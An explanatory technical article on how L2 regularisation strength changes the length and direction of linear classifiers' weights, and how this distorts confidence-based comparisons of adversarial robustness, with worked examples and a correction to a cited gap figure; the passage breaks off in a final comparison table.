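# How regularisation strength affects comparisons of adversarial robustness across classifiers

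## Scores, confidence and adversarial robustness

Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone alters its input to make it fail. Researchers often compare classifiers by how large an alteration the attacker needs. Regularisation constrains a classifier's parameters during training so that they don't fit the training data too closely. A common kind, the L2 penalty, also lowers the classifier's confidence in its predictions. Some robustness tests depend on that confidence, so two classifiers can get different results simply because one was regularised more strongly. The reason is easiest to see in linear classifiers, because most of the quantities involved have exact formulas.

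### Scores and the decision boundary

A binary classifier sorts inputs into two classes, which the formulas below label +1 and −1. The input x is a list of numbers, called features. A linear classifier has one weight for each feature and a constant b, the bias, and from these it computes a score:

s(x) = w·x + b

Here w is the list of weights, and w·x is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight. The classifier predicts +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. The decision boundary is the set of inputs whose score is exactly zero. It is a line when there are two features, a plane when there are three, and a hyperplane when there are more.

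Suppose a toy spam filter uses two features, the number of times a message contains the word "free" and the number of links in it. The weights are 0.6 and 0.8, and the bias is −1. A message with three uses of "free" and four links scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 − 1 = 4, and the filter marks it as spam.

Halving the weights and bias gives weights of 0.3 and 0.4 and a bias of −0.5. The same message then scores 2. Every other score also halves but keeps its sign, so the two filters classify every message the same way. Their weight vectors point in the same direction and differ only in length, ‖w‖, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. This length, called the weight scale, is 1 for the original filter and 0.5 for the halved one.

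### From score to confidence

The logistic function turns a score into a probability for class +1:

σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

For the message above, the original filter gives a 98.2% confidence that it is spam, and the halved filter gives 88.1%. The formula only converts a score into a confidence, and doesn't guarantee that predictions made at 95% confidence are right 95% of the time.

The logit, logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), is the inverse of the logistic function and gives the score that corresponds to a confidence p.

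| Confidence in class +1 | Score |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | −2.944 |
| 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.201 |
| 0.95 | 2.944 |
| 0.99 | 4.595 |

The score at a probability of 0.95 is ln 19, because 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, and the score at 0.05 is its negative. An attacker who wants to push a prediction from 5% to 95% therefore has to raise the score by 5.889. *Adversarial vulnerability bounds for Gaussian process classification* (Smith, Grosse and colleagues, 2023) gives 2.94 for this change, but that is the distance from 50% to 95%, which is half the required increase. The scale is also uneven, since going from 50% to 55% raises the score by about 0.2, while going from 95% to 99% raises it by about 1.65.

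Sources use these terms differently. The scikit-learn documentation for *LogisticRegression* calls the raw score a "confidence score", although it can be any real number and is not a probability. Below, "score" means s(x), and "confidence" means the probability given by the logistic function.

### Logistic regression and its penalty

Logistic regression is a method for finding w and b from labelled examples. The obvious thing to minimise would be the number of mistakes on the training data. The trouble, as Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, explain, is that a count of mistakes gives gradient descent nothing to follow: nudge the weights slightly and the count almost always stays where it was. Logistic regression replaces the count with a smooth charge for each training point,

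ln(1 + e^(−y s(x)))

where y is the point's true label, +1 or −1. The charge is minus the logarithm of the confidence that the classifier gives to the correct class. It is 0.693 for a point on the boundary, about 0.05 for a point on the correct side with a score of size 3, and about 3.05 for a point equally far on the wrong side. Correct predictions near the boundary still cost something, which in effect makes the method seek a safety margin.

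The L2 penalty adds a charge for the squared length of the weight vector. With it, training minimises

½‖w‖² + C Σ ln(1 + exp(−y s(x)))

where the sum runs over all the training points. The penalty is there to prevent overfitting, which is what happens when a classifier adapts itself to accidents of its training data, such as one mislabelled email, and then does worse on new data. Because weight now has a price, training accepts a larger weight only where it improves the fit by enough to pay for itself. Tanay and Griffin illustrate this with a training set that contains a single noisy point. Without the penalty, the classifier contorts its boundary to get that point right; with enough of it, the classifier lets the point go. The penalty shortens w and can also turn it.

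The constant C multiplies the fit term, so it is the inverse of the regularisation strength, and a small C means strong regularisation. In scikit-learn the L2 penalty is on by default with C = 1, so anyone who uses the default settings gets a regularised classifier. A user who wants no penalty has to set C to infinity. The effect of a given C also depends on the size of the training set. The fit term is a sum that grows with the number of training points, while the penalty term does not, so C = 1 regularises much more strongly on 100 examples than on 10,000.

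### Adversarial examples

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines adversarial examples as samples whose classification an attacker can change to a class of their choice, often with minimal alteration. NIST traces the idea to work by Kearns and Li in 1988, and credits two 2004 papers, by Dalvi and colleagues and by Lowd and Meek, with demonstrating adversarial examples against linear spam filters. Szegedy and colleagues later coined the term "adversarial examples" and showed that deep neural networks for image classification were also vulnerable to them.

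Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, calls x + δ an adversarial example for an input x with true label y if the change δ is no larger than some limit ε and the classifier does not predict y at x + δ. Under this definition, an input that the classifier already gets wrong counts as a successful attack with no change. Zhao's local robust radius instead ignores the true label and measures the size of the smallest change that switches the classifier's prediction. The two notions agree on inputs that the classifier gets right.

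Both require a measure of the size of a change, and three measures are common. Suppose an attacker changes three features by 3, 0 and −4.

- **L0** counts the features that changed, here 2. It suits an attacker who can reach only part of the input but can do what they like there. NIST's example is an attack by Eykholt and colleagues, who stuck black and white stickers on road signs to fool a sign classifier.
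- **L2** is ordinary straight-line length, here √(9 + 16) = 5. Szegedy and colleagues used it when they searched for the smallest overall change to an image that would give it a chosen wrong label.
- **L∞** (L-infinity) is the largest change to any single feature, here 4. It suits an attacker who may touch every pixel of a digital image, but each one only slightly. Tests on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, often allow 8/255, which is eight steps on the 8-bit scale that stores each colour value.

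Which of these measures is appropriate depends on the attack. Many papers choose a measure that reflects what a human viewer would notice. Smith and colleagues argue that the choice should also reflect what the attacker can change, and they favour L0 because a real attacker often controls only some of the features that a spam filter reads, or only a patch of a road sign.

### The distance from a point to the boundary

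For a linear classifier the smallest L2 change that reaches the boundary has an exact formula. A change δ alters the score by w·δ. To get from x to the boundary, the attacker needs w·δ = −s(x). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, w·δ can never exceed ‖w‖ times ‖δ‖ in size, so δ must be at least |s(x)| / ‖w‖ long. A change of exactly that length does the job if it runs parallel to w, because then no part of the movement goes to waste. The distance is therefore

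|s(x)| / ‖w‖

In the toy spam filter, the message with score 4 lies 4 / 1 = 4 units from the boundary. The nearest point on the boundary has 0.6 uses of "free" and 0.8 links, which no real email has, because the distance calculation does not restrict counts to whole numbers. The halved filter gives the same distance, 2 / 0.5 = 4, because its boundary is in the same place.

A classifier's margin is the smallest such distance over a correctly classified training set. Among linear classifiers that separate the training data, the one with the largest margin is the most robust on those points.

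Other ways of measuring change need a different denominator, the dual norm. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias (2021)* gives the standard definition: the dual norm of w is the largest value that |w·δ| can take when δ has size at most 1. In other words, it is the most that one unit of change can do to the score. Writing it as ‖w‖\*, the general distance is

|s(x)| / ‖w‖\*

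L2 is its own dual, while L1 (the sum of the absolute weights) and L∞ are duals of each other. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, prove the formula for the whole family of such measures with Hölder's inequality, which generalises Cauchy–Schwarz. If an attacker may change both features of the toy message at once and only the larger change counts, the denominator is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, and the distance drops from 4 to about 2.86.

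That drop becomes large when there are many features. Suppose a linear classifier takes images of 28 × 28 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, and its 784 weights are all 0.1. An L∞ change of 8/255 on every pixel moves the score by 784 × 0.1 × 8/255, or about 2.46, which is enough to overturn a prediction made with 91% confidence. Zhao considers this accumulation of tiny changes the clearest explanation of why adversarial examples are not a numerical accident. Tanay and Griffin place the emphasis elsewhere, arguing that adversarial examples exist because the boundary lies close to the data, and that this can happen in any number of dimensions, including two.

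Doubling a change does not double its L0 size, so L0 is not a true norm and the formula does not apply to it. L0 also makes sense only when features have limits. If features could take any value, changing a single one with a non-zero weight would always be enough to flip the classification. In the spam example, the lower limit is zero because counts cannot be negative. Removing all four links lowers the score to 0.8, and removing every "free" instead lowers it to 2.2. The message is still classified as spam in either case, so the spammer has to change both features.

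Neural networks have curved decision boundaries, and computing the exact distance from an input to the boundary is usually impractical for a large network. Researchers instead run attacks and record the smallest change to the input that causes a misclassification, which can overstate the true distance if the attack is weak.

### Two questions a test can ask

A robustness test can measure how far an input has to move to reach the decision boundary, where the prediction changes, or how far it has to move before the classifier gives a wrong answer with high confidence. Attackers have pursued both aims from early on. According to NIST, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would alter the label, while Biggio and colleagues, working independently at about the same time, looked for the change that would make the classifier as confident as possible in the wrong answer.

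Comparing classifiers by their distance to the boundary is also difficult because the ranking can depend on the attack limit ε. Researchers commonly fix one limit and report the share of test inputs on which an attacker can cause an error within it. Risse and colleagues looked at 22 robustness papers from three machine-learning conferences of 2019 and 2020 and found that 12 reported results at only one limit. On CIFAR-10, with an L∞ limit of 1/255, a network trained on attacked images had an error rate of 38% under attack, against 43% for one trained with a provable defence. At 8/255 the order was reversed, with error rates of 92% and 73% respectively. They propose plotting the error rate across all limits. The resulting curve depends only on where the boundary lies relative to the data, not on the classifiers' confidence.

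The argument for examining confident errors is that some systems act on confidence. Smith and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is only 55% confident that a traffic light is green. The car should stop anyway, so an attack that produces only this much confidence does little harm. They worry about an attack that turns a 99% confident red into a 99% confident green. The argument is weaker where a system acts on the label alone. A mail filter that deletes everything with a positive score will delete a legitimate message whether it is 55% or 99% confident that the message is spam.

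There is more than one way to say what counts as confident. Tanay and Griffin reflect the input through the boundary, as in a mirror. The mirror image has the same confidence as the original but for the opposite class, and it is always exactly twice as far away as the boundary, whatever the weight scale. A test can also name a fixed level, such as 95%. The attacker then has to bring the score to zero and push it a further 2.944 beyond, so the distance for a linear classifier becomes

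(|s(x)| + 2.944) / ‖w‖\*

Halving the weights and the bias halves both |s(x)| and ‖w‖\*, so the distance to the boundary did not change in the spam example. The score threshold of 2.944 also stays the same, but it is now divided by a smaller ‖w‖\*, so the distance to a wrong answer at that confidence level grows. Of the two distances, only this one depends on the classifier's confidence.

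## How the L2 penalty changes the length and direction of the weights

Nobody trains a spam filter and then halves its weights by hand. The L2 penalty does something similar during training, but it can also turn the weight vector, and turning it moves the decision boundary. To keep the two effects apart, write the weight vector as its length times its direction:

w = ‖w‖u

Here u has length 1 and points the same way as w. The score then splits in the same way,

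s(x) = ‖w‖ d(x), where d(x) = u·x + b/‖w‖

The size of d(x) is the straight-line distance from x to the boundary, and its sign shows which side x is on. The boundary depends only on d. The weight scale ‖w‖ is how much the score changes per unit of that distance.

Multiplying w and b by the same positive number a changes the length ‖w‖ but not the direction of w. Every label stays the same, while every score is multiplied by a. A score of s corresponds to odds of e^s to 1, so multiplying the score by a raises the odds to the power a. If a classifier gives odds of 9 to 1 (90% confidence), doubling its weights and bias gives 81 to 1 (98.8%), and halving them gives 3 to 1 (75%). Only inputs exactly on the boundary keep the same confidence, which is 50%.

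Shrinking the weights leaves the boundary in place only if the bias shrinks in proportion, but the penalty applies only to w. If the toy spam filter's weights fell to 0.3 and 0.4 while its bias stayed at −1, the score of a message with one "free" and one link would drop from 0.4 to −0.3, and the message would pass as legitimate. In practice, training adjusts the bias to suit the new weights, but whether the boundary ends up in the same place depends on the data.

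### An example in which only the length changes

Suppose a training set has one feature and 100 points. Fifty points lie at −1 and have the label −1, and fifty lie at +1 and have the label +1. By symmetry the best bias is zero. Every point then has y s(x) = w, and training minimises

½w² + 100·C·ln(1 + e^(−w))

Setting the derivative to zero gives

w = 100·C·σ(−w)

The factor σ(−w) is the probability the classifier assigns to the wrong class at each training point. The left side rises with w and the right side falls, so the equation has exactly one solution for each C.

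| C | Fitted weight w | Confidence in the correct class at the training points | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.47 | 5 | 0.993 | 0 |
| 0.589 | 2.944 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 0.0372 | 1 | 0.731 | 0 |
| 0.0021 | 0.1 | 0.525 | 0 |

All four classifiers give every input the same label. Each training point is 1 unit from the boundary in every row, so an attacker who only wants to flip the label must move the point equally far each time. Yet the confidence at those points ranges from close to 100% to barely above 50%.

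With 100 points, half at −1 and half at +1, the scikit-learn default of C = 1 gives w ≈ 3.36 and a confidence of 96.6%. With 10,000 points split the same way, it gives w ≈ 7.23 and a confidence of 99.9%. Adding more of the same data therefore raises this classifier's confidence without moving its boundary.

### Why the weights grow without limit as the penalty vanishes

In the example, a larger C always gives a larger w. Raising C a thousandfold from 7.47 takes w from 5 to about 11.1. The growth is roughly logarithmic because each increase in w leaves less loss to remove, but it has no upper limit. With no penalty, no finite weight is best, because the remaining loss, 100·ln(1 + e^(−w)), falls with every increase in w and never reaches zero.

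The same thing happens whenever the training data are linearly separable, meaning that some linear classifier gets every training point right. As Zhao points out, multiplying such a classifier's weights by a large constant lowers its loss without changing its predictions. *Condition Number Analysis of Logistic Regression* (2018) states formally that on separable data the loss can get arbitrarily close to zero, but no choice of weights makes it exactly zero.

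If the data are not linearly separable, the weights usually settle at a finite length even without a penalty. Every linear classifier then misclassifies at least one point or leaves it on the boundary, and the loss on a misclassified point grows roughly in proportion to ‖w‖. At some length, this increase outweighs the reduction in loss on the correctly classified points.

Separable data are common when there are many features. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025) studies two overlapping Gaussian clouds, one per class, as the numbers of training points and features grow together. Below a critical ratio of points to features, the probability that a linear classifier can separate the training set tends to 1. This ratio depends on how far apart the clouds are and how unequal the class sizes are.

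Without a penalty, the length of the weights on separable data depends on when training stops, because software can't return infinite weights. According to *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017), the length grows with the logarithm of the number of gradient descent steps, while the direction very slowly approaches that of the maximum-margin classifier. The loss on unseen data can therefore rise even as the error rate falls, because the direction improves but the longer weights make the classifier more confident in its remaining wrong answers.

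*Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) describes a 2004 result by Rosset and colleagues that the direction of the fitted weights approaches the maximum-margin direction as the penalty strength goes to zero. If the penalty stays above zero, the fitted classifier generally does not have the largest margin.

### How the length affects the direction

In the one-feature example the weight could only point left or right, so the penalty had no direction to change. With two or more features it does. Tanay and Griffin explain the change by substituting s(x) = ‖w‖ d(x) into the loss. Each training point then costs

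ln(1 + exp(−‖w‖ y d(x)))

where y d(x) is the point's distance from the boundary, counted as negative if the point is on the wrong side. For a given set of distances, the weight scale determines which points matter.

When ‖w‖ is large, a point on the correct side costs almost nothing and a point on the wrong side costs about ‖w‖ times its distance. With ‖w‖ = 10, for instance, a point 1 unit from the boundary costs 0.00005 if it is correct and 10.00005 if it is wrong. The average loss is then approximately

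‖w‖ d_err

where d_err adds up the distances of the misclassified points and divides by the number of training points. Lowering the loss mostly means dealing with the misclassified points, even if that brings the boundary very close to all the others. Tanay and Griffin add that reducing d_err is similar to reducing the error rate but not the same thing. If every point lay exactly on the boundary, d_err would be zero and the classifier would still have learned nothing.

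When ‖w‖ is small, the curve is nearly straight over the whole range of the data, and each point costs about

ln 2 − ½‖w‖ y d(x)

With ‖w‖ = 0.1, the same correct point costs 0.644 and the wrong one 0.744. Moving any point 1 unit farther to the correct side now saves about 0.05, whether or not the point was already safe. The average loss is approximately

ln 2 − ½‖w‖ d_adv

where d_adv, which Tanay and Griffin call the adversarial distance, is the average of y d(x) over all the training points. Making the loss small in this regime means making the average distance large.

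Megyeri (2023), in *Applications of Adversarial Robustness Analysis in Machine Learning*, describes the same contrast using the logistic curve. Without a penalty, the curve steepens until it is almost a step, and the loss approximates the number of misclassified points. Every example affects the boundary's orientation when a penalty is applied.

The short-weight approximation also gives an explicit solution. Suppose that the two classes have equally many training points, n in total, and let i and j be the centroids (the average points) of classes −1 and +1. Adding the penalty to the straight-line loss and setting the derivative to zero yields

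w ≈ (C·n/4)(j − i)

Once the penalty is strong enough, the weights point along the line from one centroid to the other, and their length is proportional to C. Strengthening the penalty further changes only the length. In the one-feature example, the centroids are 2 apart, so C = 0.0021 gives a length of 0.105, close to the exact value of 0.1.

For support vector machines (SVMs), the weights can match the centroid direction exactly. An SVM is a linear classifier trained with the hinge loss, max(1 − y s(x), 0), instead of the logistic loss. The hinge loss falls linearly until the score reaches 1 on the correct side, and is zero after that. Carmichael and Marron (2017), in *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions*, prove that when the classes are the same size, the weights point along the line between the centroids for every C below a threshold. They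 give a formula for the threshold, which depends on how widely the training data are spread.

When classes differ in size, strong regularisation can change the predicted labels as well as the confidence. Carmichael and Marron fitted support vector machines to 20 points per class in two dimensions, then added one point to one class. With a small C, which means strong regularisation, the boundary moved past the smaller class and the machine assigned every point to the larger one, although the direction of its weights was still good. Logistic regression fails in the same way. As its weights shrink to zero, its bias approaches the logarithm of the ratio of the class sizes, here ln(21/20) ≈ 0.049, and it assigns every input to the larger class with about 51.2% confidence.

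### Adversarial distance and the tilting angle

The adversarial distance has a simple geometric form. With classes of equal size, the average of y d(x) over all the points is half the average of d over class +1 minus half its average over class −1. The term b/‖w‖ appears in both averages and cancels, which leaves

d_adv = ½ u·(j − i)

The product of the unit vector u with j − i is the length of j − i times the cosine of the angle between them. So

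d_adv = ½‖j − i‖ cos θ

Tanay and Griffin call θ, the angle between w and the line joining the two centroids, the tilting angle. The centroids are fixed for a given training set, so the adversarial distance depends only on θ. The distance is largest at θ = 0, where the boundary is perpendicular to the line between the centroids, as it is for the classifier that assigns each input to the nearer centroid. It falls to half its maximum at 60° and approaches zero as θ approaches 90°.

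A small invented data set with two features and 100 points shows the tilt. Forty-five points with the label +1 lie at (1, 0), and 45 with the label −1 lie at (−1, 0). The other ten are noisy: five at (−0.5, 0.1) with the label +1, and five at (0.5, −0.1) with the label −1. For the noisy points, the first feature has the opposite sign to the label, while the second has the same sign but a magnitude of only 0.1. The bias is again zero by symmetry, and solving the equations for w numerically gives the following.

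| C | w | Weight scale | θ | d_adv | Training errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | (0.042, 0.0005) | 0.042 | 0° | 0.850 | 10 |
| 1 | (2.57, 0.77) | 2.68 | 16° | 0.817 | 10 |
| 10 | (3.12, 7.02) | 7.68 | 65° | 0.354 | 10 |
| 100 | (4.08, 29.2) | 29.5 | 81° | 0.127 | 0 |
| 10,000 | (7.63, 85.7) | 86.0 | 84° | 0.085 | 0 |

From C = 0.001 to C = 1, the weight scale grows more than sixtyfold, while the direction turns by only 16°. Above C = 1, the noisy points begin to dominate the loss. To classify them correctly, the classifier must weight the second feature more than five times as heavily as the first, and only a weak penalty allows a weight that large. By C = 100, the classifier makes no training errors but has lost most of its adversarial distance. Tanay and Griffin saw the same conflict between training error and adversarial distance when they trained support vector machines on images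 of handwritten digits.

The size of the attack determines which of these classifiers is more robust. At C = 1, the classifier gets the ten noisy points wrong before any attack, and the other 90 lie 0.96 from the boundary. At C = 10,000, it classifies every point correctly, but the noisy points lie 0.055 from the boundary and the others 0.089. Under an attack that allows an L2 change of 0.05, the error rate is 10% at C = 1 and zero at C = 10,000. With an allowed change of 0.1, it is still 10% at C = 1 but 100% at C = 10,000.

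The example also shows how a vanishing penalty can lead to the largest margin while a strong penalty makes classifiers more robust. The margin is the smallest distance from a training point to the boundary, whereas d_adv is the average distance. Among the classifiers that get all 100 points right, the maximum-margin one keeps every point about 0.067 from the boundary, and no other keeps its closest point that far away. All of these classifiers are fragile here because they have to fit the noisy points. With a strong penalty, the classifier no longer separates the data, but its average distance is much larger.

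The adversarial distance, d_adv, does not depend on the bias, which cancels in the derivation. A boundary can therefore have a perfect tilting angle but lie so far to one side of the data that it misclassifies half of the points, without any effect on d_adv. Tanay and Griffin mention misplaced boundaries as the reason some of their most strongly regularised classifiers had very high error rates.

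Megyeri gives an argument for why the direction of the weights matters so much when there are many features. It compares planes through the origin by their distance from the point whose d features all equal 1. If each of a plane's weights is +1 or −1 at random, the average distance hardly depends on d and is about 0.8 for large d. The best plane is √d away, which is 28 for a 784-pixel image. A random direction is therefore almost at right angles to the best one. Megyeri concludes that robust directions are rare and that finding one probably takes quite strong regularisation. The calculation shows how much distance a poor direction can lose, but not how much a trained classifier will lose, because training doesn't pick planes at random.

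### Spreading weight over identical features

The penalty has another effect on direction, which matters for attackers who can change only a few features. Suppose that k features always have the same value x, as neighbouring pixels in an image nearly do. The score depends only on the sum of their weights,

s = (w₁ + … + w_k)x

so any two ways of dividing the same sum W fit the training data equally well. The penalty is what tells them apart, because

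w₁² + … + w_k² = W²/k + Σ(w_j − W/k)²

When k copies of a feature have weights that sum to W, the L2 penalty is smallest only when every weight equals W/k. With four copies and W = 2, the penalty ½‖w‖² is 2 if one copy has all the weight and 0.5 if each has a weight of 0.5.

Suppose every copy equals 1, so the score is 2, and an attacker may set any copy to any value between −1 and 1. The input count is the smallest number of features the attacker has to change to flip the label. If one feature has all the weight, changing it from 1 to −1 lowers the score to −2, so the input count is 1. If the weight is spread evenly, each such change lowers the score by only 1. Two changes bring the score to zero and a third flips the label, so the input count is 3.

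An L2 penalty of any strength divides weight evenly among exact copies of a feature, so a stronger penalty only reduces their total weight. Among features that are informative but not identical, a stronger penalty can also spread the weight more widely. The short-weight formula gives each feature a weight proportional to the gap between its class averages, so even an informative feature that adds little to the fit gets some weight. Less regularised classifiers can put nearly all their weight on a few features that happen to fit the training set best, as in the two-feature example above.

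Duplicating a feature also raises the classifier's confidence. When a total weight W is split equally across k copies, the penalty is one kth of the penalty for a single feature with weight W, which has the same effect on the total as multiplying C by k. In the one-feature example with C = 0.0372, replacing the feature with four copies raises the total weight from 1 to about 1.91 and the confidence at the training points from 73% to 87%. The boundary stays at x = 0.

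Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, measure how evenly a classifier spreads its weight over d features by

E = ‖w‖₁ / (d‖w‖_∞)

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights and ‖w‖_∞ is the largest of them. E equals 1 when all the weights have the same size and 1/d when a single feature has all the weight. Halving every weight leaves E unchanged, so it describes the direction of the weights and is unaffected by their length.

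### A penalty as training against an attacker

So far, any gain in robustness has looked like a by-product of the penalty. For support vector machines there is a more direct connection. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, imagine an adversary who may move the training points before the machine sees them. The adversary moves point x_i by δ_i, subject to a limit c on the total size of all the moves, and chooses the moves that make the hinge loss as large as possible. The machine then has to find the w and b for which this worst case is least bad:

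minimise over w, b: max Σ max(1 − y_i(w·(x_i − δ_i) + b), 0), subject to Σ‖δ_i‖ ≤ c

Xu and colleagues prove that this problem is equivalent to ordinary training with a norm penalty and no adversary:

minimise over w, b: c‖w‖\* + Σ max(1 − y_i s(x_i), 0)

where ‖w‖\* is the dual norm of w. The budget c becomes the strength of the penalty.

The proof bounds how much the adversary can gain from each unit of movement. Moving a point by δ lowers its score on the correct side by at most ‖w‖\* times the size of δ. The hinge loss never rises faster than the score falls, so a total budget of c can add at most c‖w‖\* to the loss. To reach that maximum, the adversary needs a point already on the sloping part of the hinge, where the loss rises by as much as the score falls. If the data are not separable, every classifier has such a point, and the adversary can use the entire budget on it.

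The result comes with several conditions.

- The training data must not be separable. If they are, all the points may lie beyond the sloping part of the hinge, and the adversary uses up some of the budget just to reach it. The penalised loss is then only an upper limit on the worst case.
- The loss must be the hinge loss. The logistic loss always rises more slowly than the score falls, so for logistic regression the penalised loss is again an upper limit and not an exact match.
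- All the training points share one budget. If each of m points had its own budget of c, the corresponding penalty could be as large as mc, which Xu and colleagues consider too conservative. Robustness tests normally do give the attacker a separate budget for every input.
- The penalty is the norm itself, whereas the usual L2 penalty squares it. Squaring leads to the same set of solutions, but at different values of c.

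Xu and colleagues use the equivalence to explain why regularised classifiers tend to be more robust. It is only a partial explanation, because their adversary tries to raise the loss, and the loss depends on the weight scale. Shortening w reduces c‖w‖\*, the amount by which the adversary can raise the loss, even when the boundary stays where it is and the same moves flip the same labels. The protection that the theorem describes therefore comes partly from distance to the boundary and partly from lower confidence.

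### Matching the penalty to the attack

The equivalence also indicates which norm to penalise. An attacker who can change the input by at most ε in a given norm can move the score by at most ε‖w‖\*, where ‖w‖\* is the dual norm of the weights, so the penalty should limit ‖w‖\*. The dual norm is L2 for an L2 attack, L1 for an L∞ attack, and L∞ (the size of the largest single weight) for an L1 attack, which limits the sum of the absolute changes.

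The table compares the two ways of dividing a total weight of 2 among the four identical features, starting from an input where every feature equals 1 and the score is 2.

| Measure of the attack | Distance to the boundary, one weight of 2 | Distance to the boundary, four weights of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | 1 | 2 |
| L∞ | 1 | 1 |
| L1 | 1 | 4 |

Spreading the weight doubles the L2 distance and quadruples the L1 distance, but does not change the L∞ distance, because an L∞ attacker changes all four features at once. Leaving out a feature that contributes little to the score can increase the L∞ distance, because the feature's whole weight counts in the denominator. *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (2018) proves that, for linear classifiers, maximising expected accuracy under L∞ attack leads to sparse weights, many of which are zero. However, sparse weights make the classifier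 easier to fool by changing only a few features.

Demontis and colleagues tested the matching rule on attackers of the second kind. Their spam filter used 200 features, each recording whether a certain word was present, so the L1 size of an attack was the number of words changed. Their detector of malicious PDF files used counts of 114 keywords, which the attacker could add but not remove. For each task, they trained support vector machines with different penalties on 500 examples, then attacked the malicious files or emails among 500 others. They averaged the results over five repetitions. As the attacker changed more features, detection performance fell most slowly for the machine with the L∞ penalty, as the theory predicts.

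The test scored each machine by how well it ranked malicious examples above legitimate ones at low false-alarm rates. Multiplying all of a machine's scores by a positive number doesn't change that ranking, so the scale of the weights can't explain the result. The tuning might explain part of it, because Demontis and colleagues chose each machine's C by a criterion that rewarded even weights as well as accuracy. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the norm. More even weights also didn't always make a machine more secure. On the PDF files, a machine whose penalty mixed the L1 and L∞ norms withstood attack better than the standard L2 machine, even though its weights were less even. Demontis and colleagues attribute this to the one-sided attack. E is based on the assumption that an attacker can raise or lower every feature, but when a keyword can't be safely removed, the attacker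 can change that feature in only one direction.

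## Why a fixed confidence threshold distorts the comparison

Smith and colleagues judge a classifier by how hard it is to cause a confident misclassification, a change to an input that moves the classifier from a confident prediction of one class to a confident prediction of the other. For example, an attack might change a self-driving car's prediction from a confident red light to a confident green. Earlier work on high-confidence adversarial examples required only that the attack end in a confident prediction, not that it also start from one.

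No useful guarantee about labels alone can cover every possible input, seen or unseen, because some inputs lie so close to the decision boundary that the slightest change flips the label. If an attack must instead move the classifier from confidence in one label to confidence in the other, every successful attack has to cross a gap in score. With fixed thresholds of 5% and 95% for every classifier, that gap is 5.889.

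But requiring a confident start excludes some harmful attacks. If a car's classifier identifies a red light with only 55% confidence, the car will still stop, and an attacker who changes that to green with 95% confidence does as much harm as one who started from a confident red. This attack only has to raise the score by 3.145, but the definition doesn't count it.

### Counting the inputs an attacker must change

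If every feature lies between 0 and 1, as pixel brightness often does, changing one feature moves a linear classifier's score by at most the absolute value of that feature's weight. Adding the absolute weights from largest to smallest until the total reaches a given gap therefore gives the minimum number of features that must change to cross it. With weights of 3, 2, 1.5 and 0.5, the running totals are 3, 5, 6.5 and 7, so crossing a gap of 5.889 takes at least three features.

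The sum is only a lower bound on the number of changes an attacker needs, because it ignores the input's starting score. No attacker can cause a confident misclassification with fewer changes, whatever the input. Succeeding with exactly that many also requires an input whose other features already put the score at the right level, and such an input may not exist.

Security researchers had already counted features in a similar way, but only up to the decision boundary. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2020) uses a measure called hardness of evasion, which for yes-or-no features is the smallest number an attacker must change to make a malicious sample pass as legitimate, averaged over many malicious samples. The classifier's score only has to change sign, so halving the weights and bias leaves the measure unchanged.

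An experiment on malicious PDF files in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017) fits this. The attack on a linear support vector machine kept raising the feature with the largest weight, usually the count of a single keyword, until it reached its upper limit. Between 5 and 10 modifications almost always got the file past the detector, whatever the value of C. (Several modifications could fall on the same feature, so these are not input counts.)

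### The handwritten digits, with the right gap

In the 2019 version of their paper, Smith and colleagues counted the pixels an attacker would have to change in a real classifier's input. They took 100 8 × 8 pixel images of 3s and 5s from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and trained logistic regression with an L2 penalty and C = 1. It classified 84.5% of the test images correctly. Its two largest weights, 1.26 and 1.14, add up to 2.40. This is less than the gap, which they took to be 2.94, so they concluded that an attacker has to alter at least three pixels.

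The gap from 5% to 95% is twice that. After the first pixel, no pixel can contribute more than 1.14, so five pixels change the score by at most

1.26 + 4 × 1.14 = 5.82

This falls just short of 5.889, so the attacker needs at least six pixels. The real number is probably higher, since four more weights are unlikely to be as large as the second. An easier attack, which pushes an undecided input from 50% to 95%, needs at least three pixels.

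An illustration with two features contains the same slip. In the 2019 version, Smith and colleagues draw the thresholds at scores of −1.47 and +1.47, which correspond to confidences of 18.7% and 81.3%. The journal version drops the digit example but still contains the slip.

The argument still holds after the correction. The illustration shows logistic regression with three strengths of regularisation penalty. With the weakest, changing one feature is enough to cross the gap. With the middle one, both features must change, and with the strongest, changing both isn't enough. The same sequence occurs with a gap of 5.889, but at weaker penalties.

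In fact, a strong enough penalty puts any fixed gap out of reach. Training always has the option of setting all the weights and the bias to zero, which costs C·n·ln 2 for n training points. The fitted classifier can't cost more than that, so ½‖w‖² is at most C·n·ln 2. With d features, the sum of the absolute weights is at most √d times ‖w‖, and therefore

|w₁| + … + |w_d| ≤ √(2·C·n·d·ln 2)

For 100 images of 64 pixels, the right-hand side drops below 5.889 once C is less than about 0.0039. Below that value, even an attacker who repaints the entire image can't move the classifier's confidence from 5% to 95%. The bound holds for any images and labels, so with C this small, a classifier trained on labels assigned by coin toss would be useless but would still count as impossible to fool under this test.

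### One boundary, two results

Consider three classifiers with two features, each between 0 and 1. The second is the first with its weights and bias halved.

| Classifier | Weights | Bias | Lowest and highest confidence in class +1 | Input count for a gap of 5.889 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (6, 1) | −3.5 | 2.9%, 97.1% | 1 |
| A halved | (3, 0.5) | −1.75 | 14.8%, 85.2% | unreachable |
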